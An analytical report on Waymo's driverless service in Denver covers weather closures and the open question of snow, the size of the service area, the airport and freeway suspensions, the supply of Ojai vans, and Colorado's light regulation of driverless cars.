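Waymo can't take all its vans off the streets instantly. If the longest ride has 20 minutes left and the depot is another 20 minutes away, the last van needs 40 minutes to get back, or 80 if snow halves its speed. With snow falling at an inch an hour, more than an inch would fall in those 80 minutes. Waymo therefore has to decide to stop service while the roads are still fairly good, even though stopping seems less necessary then.

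Waymo can reduce service in bad weather without stopping it entirely, by sending some cars home early or keeping them off certain streets. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transportation agency, said regulators should ask how many self-driving cars are reasonable for a given time of day, area and weather (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*).

### From Christmas 2025 to the floods of May 2026

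Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 and told riders in the app that the reason was a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service. It had reopened the service by the next day.

Five days earlier, on 20 December, a power cut unrelated to weather left tens of thousands of people in San Francisco without electricity. Some Waymo cars stopped in traffic and added to the gridlock, and the company paused its service then too. It later said it would update the fleet to cope better with power cuts. The same problem could occur in Denver, because heavy, wet snow brings down branches and power lines. The cars would then have to deal with dark traffic lights and slippery roads at the same time.

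On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo entered a flooded lane in San Antonio during extreme weather. Waymo found that its software could let cars drive into flooded roads with higher speed limits, which led to the May recall. Tolomia reports that Waymo had no finished fix when it filed the recall. Instead, it sent out a temporary software update that limited where and when the cars could drive if there was a higher risk of flooding on fast roads.

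On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta during heavy rain and sat there for about an hour before the company recovered it. Waymo said the rain had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood watch, warning or advisory.

The next day Waymo stopped service in Atlanta. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston because forecasters expected severe weather across Texas, and it suspended freeway rides nationwide, partly because of construction zones. Arauz Peña reports in *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* that the company cited flash floods in parts of Texas, Atlanta and Nashville, and said it would resume service in Dallas only when it was safe to do so. Waymo described such closures as "proactive decisions".

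Waymo suspended service proactively in Texas, but in Atlanta it did so only after one of its cars had driven into floodwater. Official alerts came too late for the company to act in time, and the car's software failed to keep it off the flooded road. The car stopped there and was recovered an hour later, a wait that could have been dangerous for a passenger.

### Two closures in November 2026

On the morning of Wednesday, 18 November, a line of storms crossed the San Francisco Bay Area and prompted a ground stop at the main airport until noon. Shortly after 11 a.m., Waymo shut down service across the region, from San Francisco down the Peninsula to the South Bay. According to Focal News, the company said it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced operations before shutting down.

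Even so, Waymo left some cars out long enough to cause the traffic jams that Campbell reported. One stalled on Oak Street as the water rose. Reducing the fleet in stages probably meant fewer cars got stuck, but Waymo has not said how many were on the road when it stopped service.

Four days later, on Sunday, Waymo announced another closure, this time before the storm, to start at 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), Waymo cited forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), unusually high tides, and public safety advisories. It also noted that Mayor Daniel Lurie and other officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

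Waymo's timing was cautious. Lurie thanked the company for its decision, but in the same message he told residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel if they could. The tides would not peak until Tuesday and Wednesday, so Waymo was closed on a day when the mayor still expected people to drive. It avoided bringing its cars back through rising water, but left riders without service on what may have been a manageable day.

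| Closed from | Area | Reason | Reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco | Flash flood warning | By 26 December |
| 21 May 2026 | Atlanta | Car stuck on a flooded road | Tolomia gives no date |
| By 22 May 2026 | Dallas and Houston | Forecast of severe weather | Dallas by 4 August and Houston by 20 August, at the latest |
| 18 November 2026 | Bay Area | Storm and flooding | Before the next closure, five days later |
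| 23 November 2026 | Bay Area | Storm forecast, high tides and official advice | ABC News gives no date |

Waymo opened its service in the two Texas cities to everyone on the August dates, so the closures there were probably much shorter than the table allows.

### What floods teach about snow

These closures show that Waymo is willing to give up a day's fares and can shut down a large service at short notice. Both would help in a Denver blizzard, as would the lesson from Atlanta that official alerts can come too late.

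Waymo's responses to weather in San Francisco and Atlanta reveal little about how it would handle an ordinary snowy day. A robotaxi should never drive into deep water, but it can often avoid a flooded street by taking another. Snow covers every street, so Waymo has to either let its cars drive on it or suspend service, and nothing it did in those two cities indicates which it would choose with two inches on the ground.

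Forecasters can usually predict snow further ahead than a flash flood. Early on Saturday, 5 December 2026, *Snowstorm Weather Forecast In Colorado* (Rhodes, 2026) reported that snow would reach Denver late that day. The amount of snow is harder to predict. Before a smaller storm that week, two computer models produced different forecasts for Colorado, and *Two West Waves Bring Heavy Snow to the Mountains* (Lockley, 2026) reported that one showed heavy snow possibly reaching Denver. Warm ground was also likely to melt some of the snow that fell in the city.

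With forecasts like that, a careful company will sometimes close unnecessarily. Suppose Waymo considered a fleet stranded in a storm five times as bad as closing for a day. It should then close whenever the chance of such a storm was above 20%. At exactly 20%, four out of five closures would be unnecessary. Riders might reasonably wonder why robotaxis equipped with heaters weren't running on a day of light flurries.

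Reopening after snow also differs from reopening after a flood. Floodwater often drains within hours of the rain, though high tides can slow it down. Snow can stay on the road for days and turn to ice. In November, Waymo told Bay Area riders that it would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast is clear". In a flood, both tend to happen at about the same time, but in Denver the sky often clears before the roads improve. After the snow of 6 December, forecasters expected a clear night with temperatures in the teens Fahrenheit (about −12 to −7°C) at lower elevations, cold enough to freeze any slush left by traffic.

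The biggest difference may be how often the bad weather comes. Waymo can close in San Francisco for a few stormy days a year without much harm to its business. If it closed in Denver for 30 snowy days between November and April, it would be shut for one day in six during those months. People could not depend on it to get to work, and Waymo would fall well short of the reliable winter service it promised in its 2025 post. It therefore has a much stronger reason to drive through light snow than through a flood.

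### Weather limits in Europe

In the European Union, Waymo would have to settle its weather limits with a regulator before opening. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, as The Next Web describes it, the approval of a self-driving system covers its operational design domain, including environmental restrictions such as weather. A car that reaches the edge of the domain must carry out a minimal risk maneuver and come to a minimal risk condition. If the approval excluded snow-covered roads, a robotaxi caught in heavy snow would have to stop by law. This will matter in Munich, where Waymo planned to begin mapping in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027. In the United States, Waymo's description of its domain for California regulators rules out driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice, so The Next Web simplifies a little when it treats the American limits as the company's own judgment.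 Under the European rules, Waymo could still close a city in weather that its approval allowed.

### Denver's first snow with public riders

When Waymo opened in Denver in September, it did not say whether its cars would carry riders in snow, and it had not announced that it had finished validating them for snow. Waymo's Chris Bonelli had told The Colorado Sun in August that the Ojai was made for snow, but he was referring to its heaters and self-cleaning sensors, which do not guarantee that Waymo will run the vans in a storm. Kothari wrote at the launch that "we'll soon find out" how the vans would cope with snow-covered signs and faint lane markings.

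The dry winter before had given Waymo little chance to practice these decisions in Denver, and March probably added few more. Statewide, it was 9.8°F warmer than normal and the third driest March on record, according to the Colorado Climate Center's *Water Year 2026 In Review* (2026). These statewide figures don't rule out a snowy day or two in the city.

The next winter also started late. Denver's first accumulating snow usually comes around 19 October, Lockley writes, but the city had no measurable snow (at least 0.1 inches on the ground) in October or November 2026, according to Focal News' *Denver Nears Record for Latest First Measurable Snow as Winter Stays Away* (2026). A few flakes fell on 21 November, too few to measure. By 1 December the city was nine days from its record for the latest first measurable snow, set on 10 December 2021.

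Waymo therefore had to make almost no decisions about snow in Denver during its first three months of public rides. Even if it ran a full service throughout that time, this would not show what the cars can do on snow-covered roads.

Some snowflakes fell in Denver on the afternoon of Wednesday, 2 December. Rhodes calls them the first of the season, although some also fell on 21 November, and does not say whether any snow settled. The forecast for the following weekend was 5 to 8 inches of snow.

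Snow reached the Denver area and the Interstate 25 corridor on the morning of Sunday, 6 December, and covered the roads, according to 星島日報's *科羅拉多州冬季風暴 部分地區積雪8至12吋* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Forecasters expected it to ease around noon. Parts of Colorado had 8 to 12 inches by then, but that figure is not a measurement for the streets where Waymo operates. The snow had been especially heavy in the southern foothills of the Front Range, and forecasters expected the most snow around Denver to fall south and east of the city.

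This was the first well-documented case of snow-covered roads in Denver since Waymo began carrying the public. No news report up to that day appears to describe Waymo's response. Its vans may have driven as usual, driven more slowly or stayed in the depot. The same uncertainty applies to 21 November and 2 December.

The lack of reports is not evidence for any of these. Reporters are unlikely to write about a van that drives normally through snow, and they could also miss a closure of a few hours on a Sunday morning. At the launch, Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that Waymo had started with selected riders and planned to add others on a rolling basis. If rides were still limited to invited riders in December, fewer people would have opened the app and found the service closed.

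## Where the cars run in Denver and how the service was to grow

Over the summer of 2026, Waymo's service area in Denver grew from a few central neighborhoods to about 60 square miles. The area does not include Denver International Airport, and Waymo does not offer freeway rides in the city.

### From a few neighborhoods to 60 square miles

The first driverless trips, in July, were for employees only and were limited to certain neighborhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. Waymo did not say how large the zone was.

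On 18 August, Waymo's Chris Bonelli showed The Colorado Sun a map of about 50 square miles. The University of Denver marked the southern end of the mapped area, and the interchange where U.S. 36 meets Interstate 25 marked the northern end. Central Park was on the eastern side, and the jagged western edge touched Sheridan Boulevard in places. It also appeared to include part of Glendale, a small city surrounded by Denver.

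Two weeks later, Prentzel gave the launch area as 60 square miles but described it with the same four landmarks. Waymo may have moved parts of the boundary outward in the meantime, or Bonelli may have been rounding, since 50 square miles is his standard figure for a new Waymo city. A rectangle touching all four landmarks would cover about 80 square miles, so the launch area must leave out sizable parts along its edges, whichever figure is right.

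Axios described the same 60 square miles by neighborhood, from Cory-Merrill north to North Washington and from Villa Park east to City Park. City Park is a couple of miles west of Central Park, so the descriptions are rough, and a rider near the edge would need to check the app.

The service area includes downtown, Capitol Hill and Cherry Creek. It also includes the venues where Denver's big professional teams play: Coors Field (baseball), Ball Arena (basketball and hockey) and Empower Field (football). Trips must start and end in the area, so a fan who lives in Aurora or Lakewood can't take a Waymo from home to a game.

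Waymo does not appear to have enlarged its Denver service area between the launch and early December. In its launch post, Waymo wrote only that it planned to "gradually expand" in all its cities.

### Is that most of Denver?

The service area of 60 square miles is 39% of Denver's official area of about 155 square miles. The Colorado Sun wrote in both August and September that the service would cover most of the city, which is wrong by that measure.

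However, roughly a third of Denver's official area is airport land, much of it runways and open prairie. Without the airport, the city has about 103 square miles, and Waymo's 60 square miles cover up to 58% of that. The true share is a little lower because the service area includes Glendale and North Washington, which are outside the city limits. If they made up 5 of the 60 square miles, the share would be 53%. It is therefore fair to say that the launch area covers most of Denver if the airport doesn't count. The 50 square miles of August would have been just under half, at 49%.

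The service area covers downtown and many of the denser neighborhoods around it, so it probably includes a larger share of Denver's trips than of its land. It excludes Montbello and Green Valley Ranch in the northeast and Bear Valley and Marston in the southwest, which together have tens of thousands of residents.

### "Land and expand"

Bonelli called Waymo's approach "land and expand". The company starts with about 50 square miles, usually most of downtown and the surrounding neighborhoods, and adds more once it has gained confidence. Nashville fits this pattern, as Waymo reported a service area of 50 square miles there in September 2026, five months after the first invited riders began taking trips.

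Waymo set the Denver boundaries itself, and The Colorado Sun reported that any expansion would depend on customer demand and on the company meeting its safety goals. Each expansion repeats some of the launch work, starting with mapping, which took at least three months for the original area. Mapping a few adjoining neighborhoods should take less time.

Waymo then has to validate the software on those streets. Much of the evidence from the first 60 square miles should apply to similar neighboring streets, but less of it to faster roads or steeper hills. For winter, the company also needs to know how the city plows the new streets and where snow leaves room to stop.

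A larger service area also needs more places to charge and clean the vans. A van that returns to a depot twice a day drives 12 miles on those trips if the depot is 3 miles away, and 40 miles if it is 10 miles away. At 20 mph, the 40 miles take two hours, during which the van can't carry passengers.

Waymo's service area in Phoenix had reached 350 square miles by August 2026, nearly six times the size of Denver's. Bonelli said that service areas "expand exponentially". If Phoenix also started with about 50 square miles in 2020, its service area has grown by an average of 40% a year. At that pace, Denver's would reach 103 square miles, the size of the city without its airport, in spring 2028, and 350 square miles in late 2031.

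That is only a rough guide. Waymo has far more cars and experience than it had in 2020, so it could expand faster in Denver. But snowy hills in new neighborhoods could slow it down, which was not a concern in Phoenix.

### How far the vans have to stretch

Waymo had "dozens" of vans in Denver at the launch and plans to have hundreds of Ojais in Colorado. Twenty-four vans in 60 square miles is one for every 2.5 square miles, and 300 would be five per square mile.

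The density affects how long people wait. If free vans are scattered at random, with n of them per square mile, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√n) miles. The table assumes that half the vans are free at any time:

| Vans | Service area | Vans per square mile | Average distance to the nearest free van |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 square miles | 0.4 | 1.1 miles |
| 60 | 60 square miles | 1 | 0.7 miles |
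| 300 | 60 square miles | 5 | 0.3 miles |
| 300 | 350 square miles | 0.9 | 0.8 miles |

In the first case, the van would have to drive about 1.4 miles on a street grid, which takes around 6 minutes at 15 mph. Few people would mind that wait, but with so few vans, there may often be none free.

Waymo's cars each average about 19 rides a day nationally, so 24 vans could give about 460 a day. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver by September. If 20,000 of them shared those rides equally, each would get one about every six weeks, or every three or four days with 300 vans. The limited number of rides is a good reason to keep a waiting list, regardless of Waymo's views on winter driving.

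The last row of the table shows how "land and expand" could thin out the service. Over an area the size of Phoenix's, 300 vans would be spread more thinly than 60 are over the present one, and keeping the present five per square mile would take 1,750. NBC Palm Springs (2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 4,000 cars in 14 cities in September, an average of nearly 290 per city. "Hundreds" would therefore make Denver a fairly ordinary Waymo city, with enough vans for good service in the center or thin service over a much wider area.

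### Denver International Airport

Waymo has wanted to serve Denver's airport from the start. At a launch party in September 2025, its marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, said the company was already talking to the airport and that riders were "clamoring for" the route, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). An airport spokesperson said only that the airport would work with Waymo to understand the operation once the company was ready.

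A year later, in August 2026, the airport told The Colorado Sun that it was still "engaging in conversations with Waymo", and at the launch it said it had set no date. Waymo will need a permit and must register as a commercial operator, as Uber and Lyft do. There is no public sign that it has applied for the permit.

At San Francisco International Airport, Waymo went from receiving a testing permit to carrying passengers in less than a year. It announced the permit in September 2025 and planned to test first with human drivers, then without them, before opening the service to the public. It was carrying passengers there by August 2026. If Denver's airport granted a permit in January 2027 and the later stages took as long, riders could expect service by the end of that year.

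Waymo's service grew much faster in Las Vegas than in Denver. Waymo announced driverless operations for both cities in the same July post, and on 22 October McCarthy reported in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* that the company was extending its service to the airport there. But the Las Vegas airport is right beside the Strip, where many of the city's visitors stay, while Denver's is about 25 miles from downtown by road.

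### Two freeway suspensions in 2026

Waymo's cars can drive on freeways, but the company has suspended freeway driving twice in 2026. The first suspension began in May, after several robotaxis drove into freeway sections closed for construction. The June recall followed, and Waymo described more than a dozen such cases in its federal filing, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

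Freeway rides began to return at the end of July, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. They came back first in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) described the software fix as better recognition of the car's surroundings and better routing. Waymo's list of freeway areas never included Denver, though by November it also included Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

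The fix did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

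On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates self-driving cars in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order became public six days later. Department spokesperson Jonathan Groveman confirmed it in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. He said the department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them. He added that this had happened after earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

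The order applies to Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). This helps explain why Waymo could say it was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, although California has no authority over freeways in other states. Rides on ordinary streets continued. Before it lifts the order, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It gave no timetable.

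Nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101, as Waymo noted. But its description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" is hard to accept, because more than a dozen cars had made the same kind of mistake before the recall and three more made it together after the fix. Construction workers on a freeway have little protection from a car that doesn't recognize the closure.

The November suspension of freeway rides did not affect Denver riders, because Waymo did not offer freeway rides there. But before it can offer them in Denver, Waymo has to satisfy itself, and probably California, that it has fixed a problem it thought it had fixed in July. Its cars also had trouble with construction in Denver, on Colfax Avenue in August, though at city speeds.

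Even without the suspension, driverless freeway testing in Denver might not have begun before March 2027 if Waymo had kept to its pace in Dallas. Waymo invited its first public riders in Dallas in February 2026. Six months later, in August, it wrote that it would "soon" begin driverless testing on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before offering freeway rides to the public.

### Why the airport and the freeways depend on each other

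Waymo's Dallas post linked freeway driving directly to airport service. The company was already running driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field, only about 6 miles from downtown, and wanted to use the freeways to "get there efficiently". The argument for using freeways is far stronger for a 25-mile trip.

The trip from downtown Denver to the airport takes about 27 minutes on the freeway at an average of 55 mph, and an hour on ordinary streets at 25 mph. The commuter train from Union Station takes 37 minutes, so for most people downtown, a robotaxi confined to ordinary streets would be slower than the train and almost certainly more expensive.

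It would also tie up the fleet. The number of vans busy with airport trips equals the number of trips that start each hour times the length of the round trip in hours. Suppose five people an hour ordered a ride to the airport. By freeway, the round trip takes about 55 minutes, so four or five vans would be busy at any time. On ordinary streets it takes two hours, so ten vans would be busy, more than 40% of a fleet of 24. With 300 vans, Waymo could easily spare ten, but passengers would still spend an hour in the car.

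There may be no route to the airport that avoids freeways entirely. Peña Boulevard, the main road to the terminal, is built as a freeway. A van could use other streets for much of the way but would probably have to join Peña for the last few miles. Waymo would then need to approve at least that stretch for driverless operation, along with the streets between Central Park and the airport, which are outside the present service area.

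Waymo has less reason to hurry with freeway driving in Denver as long as it has no airport permit, because freeways would matter most to riders on airport trips. Few trips within the 60-square-mile service area are longer than 10 miles, and the freeway might save 10 or 12 minutes on the longest of them. It would save most riders inside the area little or no time.

Waymo can still work on airport access and freeway driving at the same time. It could map the airport roads and negotiate the permit while the freeway suspension lasts, much as it tested at Love Field before its cars could take the freeway there without a specialist.

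### Where more vans would come from

Every Ojai passes through the plant in Mesa, Arizona, that Waymo runs with the car parts maker Magna. Waymo has said the plant could eventually produce tens of thousands of vehicles a year. In the summer of 2026, its output of Ojais was far below that.

Waymo had about 100 Ojais in late May and about 300 in commercial service in mid-August, an increase of roughly 17 a week, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same vans. To reach even 2,000 by the end of the year, the low end of the "thousands" that design chief Ryan Powell expected, Waymo would have needed to add almost 90 a week after mid-August.

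Denver has to share the vans with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. If Waymo divided them equally among the seven cities, Denver would need more than two years to go from 24 vans to 300 at the summer's rate, but about five months at 90 a week. Waymo might instead send more of them to Denver, the only one of the seven with regular snow.

Waymo also faces a legal limit on Chinese vehicles. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with outside networks, because it feared that China or Russia could use them to spy or could interfere with them remotely. From the 2027 model year, the rule bans self-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control. From the 2030 model year, it also bans those companies' equipment for connecting cars to outside networks.

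A third part of the rule is the most awkward for the Ojai because, from the 2027 model year, it bars carmakers under Chinese control from selling new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there. Zeekr belongs to Geely, a Chinese company, so it seems to fall under this part.

Waymo's best argument is that the van Zeekr sells it is not a connected car, because Waymo adds the self-driving system and its connections in Arizona. Bonelli relied on a similar argument when he said that the restrictions would not apply to the Ojai for now. The timing also helps Waymo, because the identification numbers that Zeekr explained to federal regulators in February were for the 2026 model year. For later vans, much depends on whether the Commerce Department accepts that a van is not "connected" until Waymo has finished it. The department can also authorize individual exceptions.

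The rule covers imports and sales, so it should not take the vans already in Denver off the road. But if the department decided against Waymo, the company could run out of new Ojais before completing its planned Colorado fleet. Waymo could reduce that risk by importing as many 2026 model-year vans as possible and fitting them out later.

Waymo's other option is to use different vehicles. It already has a growing fleet of electric Hyundai IONIQ 5s, which are built in Georgia. Hyundai is South Korean, so the cars don't raise the issue of a Chinese parent company, although their parts and software still have to comply. In July, the IONIQ 5s still had specialists on board, months after the Ojai had gone driverless. Motor1, the car news site that published Potter's article, also reported that Toyota and Waymo plan a driverless fleet of the electric bZ4X for 2027.

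Every IONIQ 5 that goes into service in Phoenix or Los Angeles could free an Ojai for Colorado, so Denver may need the IONIQ 5 even if none ever drives there. Waymo can't simply send its older Jaguar I-PACEs to Denver for the winter, because their fifth-generation system can handle only light snow, and Jaguar no longer makes the car.

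## What Colorado law allows and who objects

Federal rules may limit the supply of new Ojais, but Colorado places few limits on the vans once they reach Denver. Waymo needed no special approval from the state or the city to operate there without a human driver in any weather, including snow. It does need a state permit to carry paying passengers, and Colorado taxi companies have challenged part of the permitting process.

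### The 2017 law

The main rule, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 17-213* (2017), lets anyone use an automated driving system in the state if it is "capable of complying with every state and federal law" that applies to what it is doing. A company does not have to pass a test or apply for permission first.

The law covers Levels 4 and 5. The system must be able to steer, brake, accelerate, watch the road and decide when to turn or change lanes without human supervision. It may do so "on a part-time or full-time basis", so a system that drives only in good weather qualifies.

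Automated driving systems like the Waymo Driver are exempt from rules meant for human drivers, such as needing a license, but they must follow the rules on how to drive, such as stopping at red lights.

Lawmakers also barred state agencies, cities and counties from setting standards for automated systems that differ from those for human drivers. They reasoned that elderly and disabled people would use the cars to travel between towns, which made regulation a statewide matter. Kevin Bommer, director of the Colorado Municipal League, called the result "blanket approval" in Government Technology's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*, a Denver Post story from late 2025. He said he would not know where to send a member city or town that asked whom to talk to at the state. Waymo said it appreciated "Colorado's welcoming regulatory environment".

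The law's biggest gap is that lawmakers did not name anyone to check whether a system can obey traffic laws. In practice, Waymo makes that judgment itself when it decides its cars are ready.

### What the task force does

A company needs approval from the Colorado State Patrol and the Colorado Department of Transportation (CDOT) to test a driving system that cannot obey every traffic law. According to CDOT's *Autonomous Vehicles*, requests for approval go to the Autonomous Mobility Task Force, which includes both agencies and the state's Department of Revenue and meets as needed. Testing without approval is a class B traffic infraction, and the State Patrol may impound the vehicle until the company gets approval or swears to stop testing.

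The task force reviewed seven requests between September 2017 and August 2025, Axios reported. One company wanted to paint road markings with automated trucks, and another wanted to test shuttles in Denver, Golden and Westminster.

Task force members supported the Golden shuttles, built by the French company EasyMile, but the vehicles rarely went faster than 10 mph, stalled at roundabouts, struggled on hills and had several collisions. Riders found it quicker to walk, and the city ended the project in 2022 after less than a year.

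The task force can only advise on a system that can obey traffic law. CDOT's Kay Kelly told lawmakers in 2025 that it had identified challenges that Waymo was handling, including data privacy, cybersecurity, regulation and "sensor limitations". CDOT's director, Shoshana Lew, defended the light oversight because the cars were "operating in a fairly controlled environment". That defense was easier to make when Waymo had a dozen cars in Denver, all with people behind the wheel.

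### Did anyone have to approve driving in snow?

The 2017 law does not mention weather, and no public body had to approve Waymo's winter operation. Denver could close a street to all traffic, including Waymo's cars, during a blizzard. But the city could not order only robotaxis off the streets, because that would hold them to a different standard from human drivers.

Ordinary winter rules still apply. Drivers must drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Under Colorado's traction law, the state can also require suitable tires, chains or four-wheel drive on state highways during winter storms. The Ojai has only rear-wheel drive, so it would need the tires or chains.

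The state might have one way to intervene if Waymo's vans kept sliding through stop signs whenever it snowed. The State Patrol could argue that the system was not "capable" of obeying the law in snow and that Waymo needed approval to continue testing it in those conditions. Waymo could reply that human drivers slide too. The law includes no method for settling the question, and no one in Colorado appears to have tried this argument.

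Hoodline's AI-assisted article *Snow Or No, Waymo Robotaxis Set To Invade Denver Streets* (March 2026) gave a very different account, claiming that state regulators and local leaders would not "sign off on full commercial service" until they had seen the cars handle ice and snow.

That is almost certainly wrong. Local leaders had no power to withhold approval, and Hoodline did not name any official who had made the demand. It credited The Denver Post with details of the state's plans, but those concerned a license, insurance and crash reports, not snow. Hoodline also wrote that the state's Public Utilities Commission would formally begin oversight after Waymo started carrying passengers, which would be too late to stop the first rides.

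Waymo's statements that month also fit poorly with Hoodline's claim. The company told Westword (2026) and Denver7 (Fish) that it still expected to open later in the year despite the dry winter. It opened in September, before any new snow had fallen.

### The permit to carry passengers

The Public Utilities Commission is a three-member state board that regulates taxis, limousines, and companies such as Uber and Lyft. Its *Rules Regulating Transportation by Motor Vehicle* divide carriers into classes. Taxis and shuttles are common carriers, while charter buses and luxury limousines are "limited regulation" carriers. Uber and Lyft belong to a separate class for companies that connect riders with drivers, which fits Waymo poorly because it has no drivers.

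When the service opened, Axios reported that taxi companies had challenged "part of Waymo's state permitting", arguing that driverless cars create unfair competition and raise safety concerns. Axios did not name the permit or give more detail about the companies' argument.

According to its *Passenger Carrier FAQs*, the Colorado Public Utilities Commission can issue a limited regulation permit as soon as an application is complete, without notifying the public, and existing carriers cannot object. The taxi companies were therefore probably challenging a different kind of permit, perhaps one for a taxi or other common carrier service.

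Waymo may also have applied for more than one permit, since the companies challenged only part of its permitting. Uber Black drivers use a luxury limousine permit, which lasts a year and does not allow them to work as taxis. If Waymo started with that kind of permit, its rivals could not have objected to it. This is a guess based on the rules, and neither Waymo nor the commission has confirmed it.

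The challenge did not stop the launch on 1 September, and no decision on it appears to have been made public by early December. Waymo was charging passengers during that time, so it presumably had at least one valid permit. Airport pickups would need a separate permit.

The complaint about competition has some merit. *Transportation and Motor Vehicles* (O'Connor, 2026), an official summary of that year's legislation, lists new duties for Colorado's passenger carriers and their drivers, including background checks and safety training. Waymo avoids the cost of many such rules because it has no drivers. But those rules mainly protect passengers from bad drivers, a risk that robotaxis don't pose. Equal treatment makes more sense for vehicle inspections and insurance, because worn brakes are as dangerous in a robotaxi as in a taxi.

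The commission planned to require Waymo to report within 30 days any crash that injured someone or caused more than $5,000 in damage, according to Hoodline's account of the Denver Post story. The reports could give Colorado its own record of crashes in snow. But the commission probably could not make Waymo stop in snow while taxis kept running, since the 2017 law limits state agencies as well as cities.

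California has much stronger powers than Colorado. Its motor vehicle department could bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 because the company needs the department's permits to operate them. Colorado does not issue a permit for driverless driving, so it has no such permit to withdraw. Unlike European regulators, it also does not approve weather limits in advance.

### Who gets the ticket?

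Waymo says its cars recognize police lights and sirens and pull over. But Sherri Mendez, a Colorado State Patrol spokesperson, told The Colorado Sun that her agency could not ticket a driverless car because "Colorado law doesn't include operating companies as 'drivers'".

Colorado's 2017 law required automated systems to follow traffic rules but did not specify who is responsible for a violation. It created a penalty for unapproved testing that applies to any "person", a word that in law usually includes companies, but it created no similar penalty for running a red light.

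Parking tickets work differently because an officer can issue one to a vehicle without finding its driver. Denver's transportation department confirmed that Waymo must follow the same curbside rules as everyone else. A robotaxi could therefore get a ticket for stopping in a no-parking zone but not for speeding.

Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reported that a human driver rear-ended a Waymo in August while it was, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Under the State Patrol's reading of the law, they could not have cited anyone if the Waymo had rear-ended the other car.

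A small fine would hardly matter to a company owned by Alphabet, so the bigger loss when police can't ticket its cars is the public record that tickets create. Waymo had no recorded moving violations in Denver up to August, which may mean that the cars drove well, or only that police had no way to write a ticket. In winter, if a van slides through a red light on ice without hitting anything, there may also be no ticket and no crash report.

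The 2017 law leaves liability for crashes to existing state, federal and common law, so a person injured by a robotaxi can sue without a police citation.

### The bills of 2026

O'Connor's summary lists no 2026 bill that would let police ticket a driverless car. The closest was House Bill 26-1286, on heavy trucks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles*, the bill would have fined a company for running an automated heavy truck without the required human. The fine would have been $1,000 for a first offense and $2,000 for a second, doubling for each later offense. The requirement for a human would have expired in September 2031.

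Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 28 May, according to BillTrack50 (2026). In 2025, he had also vetoed a bill against driverless trucks. Neither veto affected Waymo's right to operate in Denver, because the 2026 bill exempted light vehicles and the 2025 bill was about trucks.

Three other bills that lawmakers passed in 2026 could matter to robotaxis, although they were not written for them:

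| Bill | Change | Possible effect on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 26-1326 | Extends the Public Utilities Commission to 2033 and orders a study of the rules for common and contract carriers | Could lead to new permit rules |
| House Bill 26-1237 | Makes stopping or parking in a bike lane a class B traffic infraction | Depends on whether police can ticket the vehicle, as they do for parking |
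| Senate Bill 26-035 | Raises penalties for speeding and improper passing | Little, as long as police cannot cite a driverless car |

The legislature may take up the ticketing problem in 2027. Doerfler (2026), in *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars*, reported on 4 December that lawmakers were looking at how to ticket the cars and what help disabled riders may need to board them. When lawmakers allowed driverless cars in 2017, one reason they gave was access for disabled people. The Ojai has accessibility features but no driver to help someone in or lift a folded wheelchair.

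Polis leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any new bill. Lawmakers could close the gap by making the company that operates a driverless car responsible for its traffic violations, without setting a new standard for how the car drives.

### Jobs, safety and the official answers

Colorado Independent Drivers United, a union of taxi, rideshare and delivery drivers, calls Waymo a "direct threat to drivers' jobs", Axios reported, citing The Denver Gazette. The threat is small for now. Waymo's 24 vans could provide roughly 460 rides a day, the work of about 30 full-time drivers if each gives 15 rides a day. With 300 vans, the figure would be 380 drivers. Some of those rides would be trips that nobody would otherwise have taken, so fewer jobs could be lost. But many drivers work part-time, so more of them could lose some of their income.

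In 2017, Colorado lawmakers wrote that automated driving would affect transit workers and "encouraged" the state to study the effects, but they did not require a study or set aside help for anyone who lost work.

Waymo's main answer to its critics, as it told The Denver Post, is that its cars are much safer than people, who drive drunk, get angry and look at their phones. This is a serious argument on dry roads, where most of Waymo's record comes from, but it doesn't address the fares that human drivers could lose.

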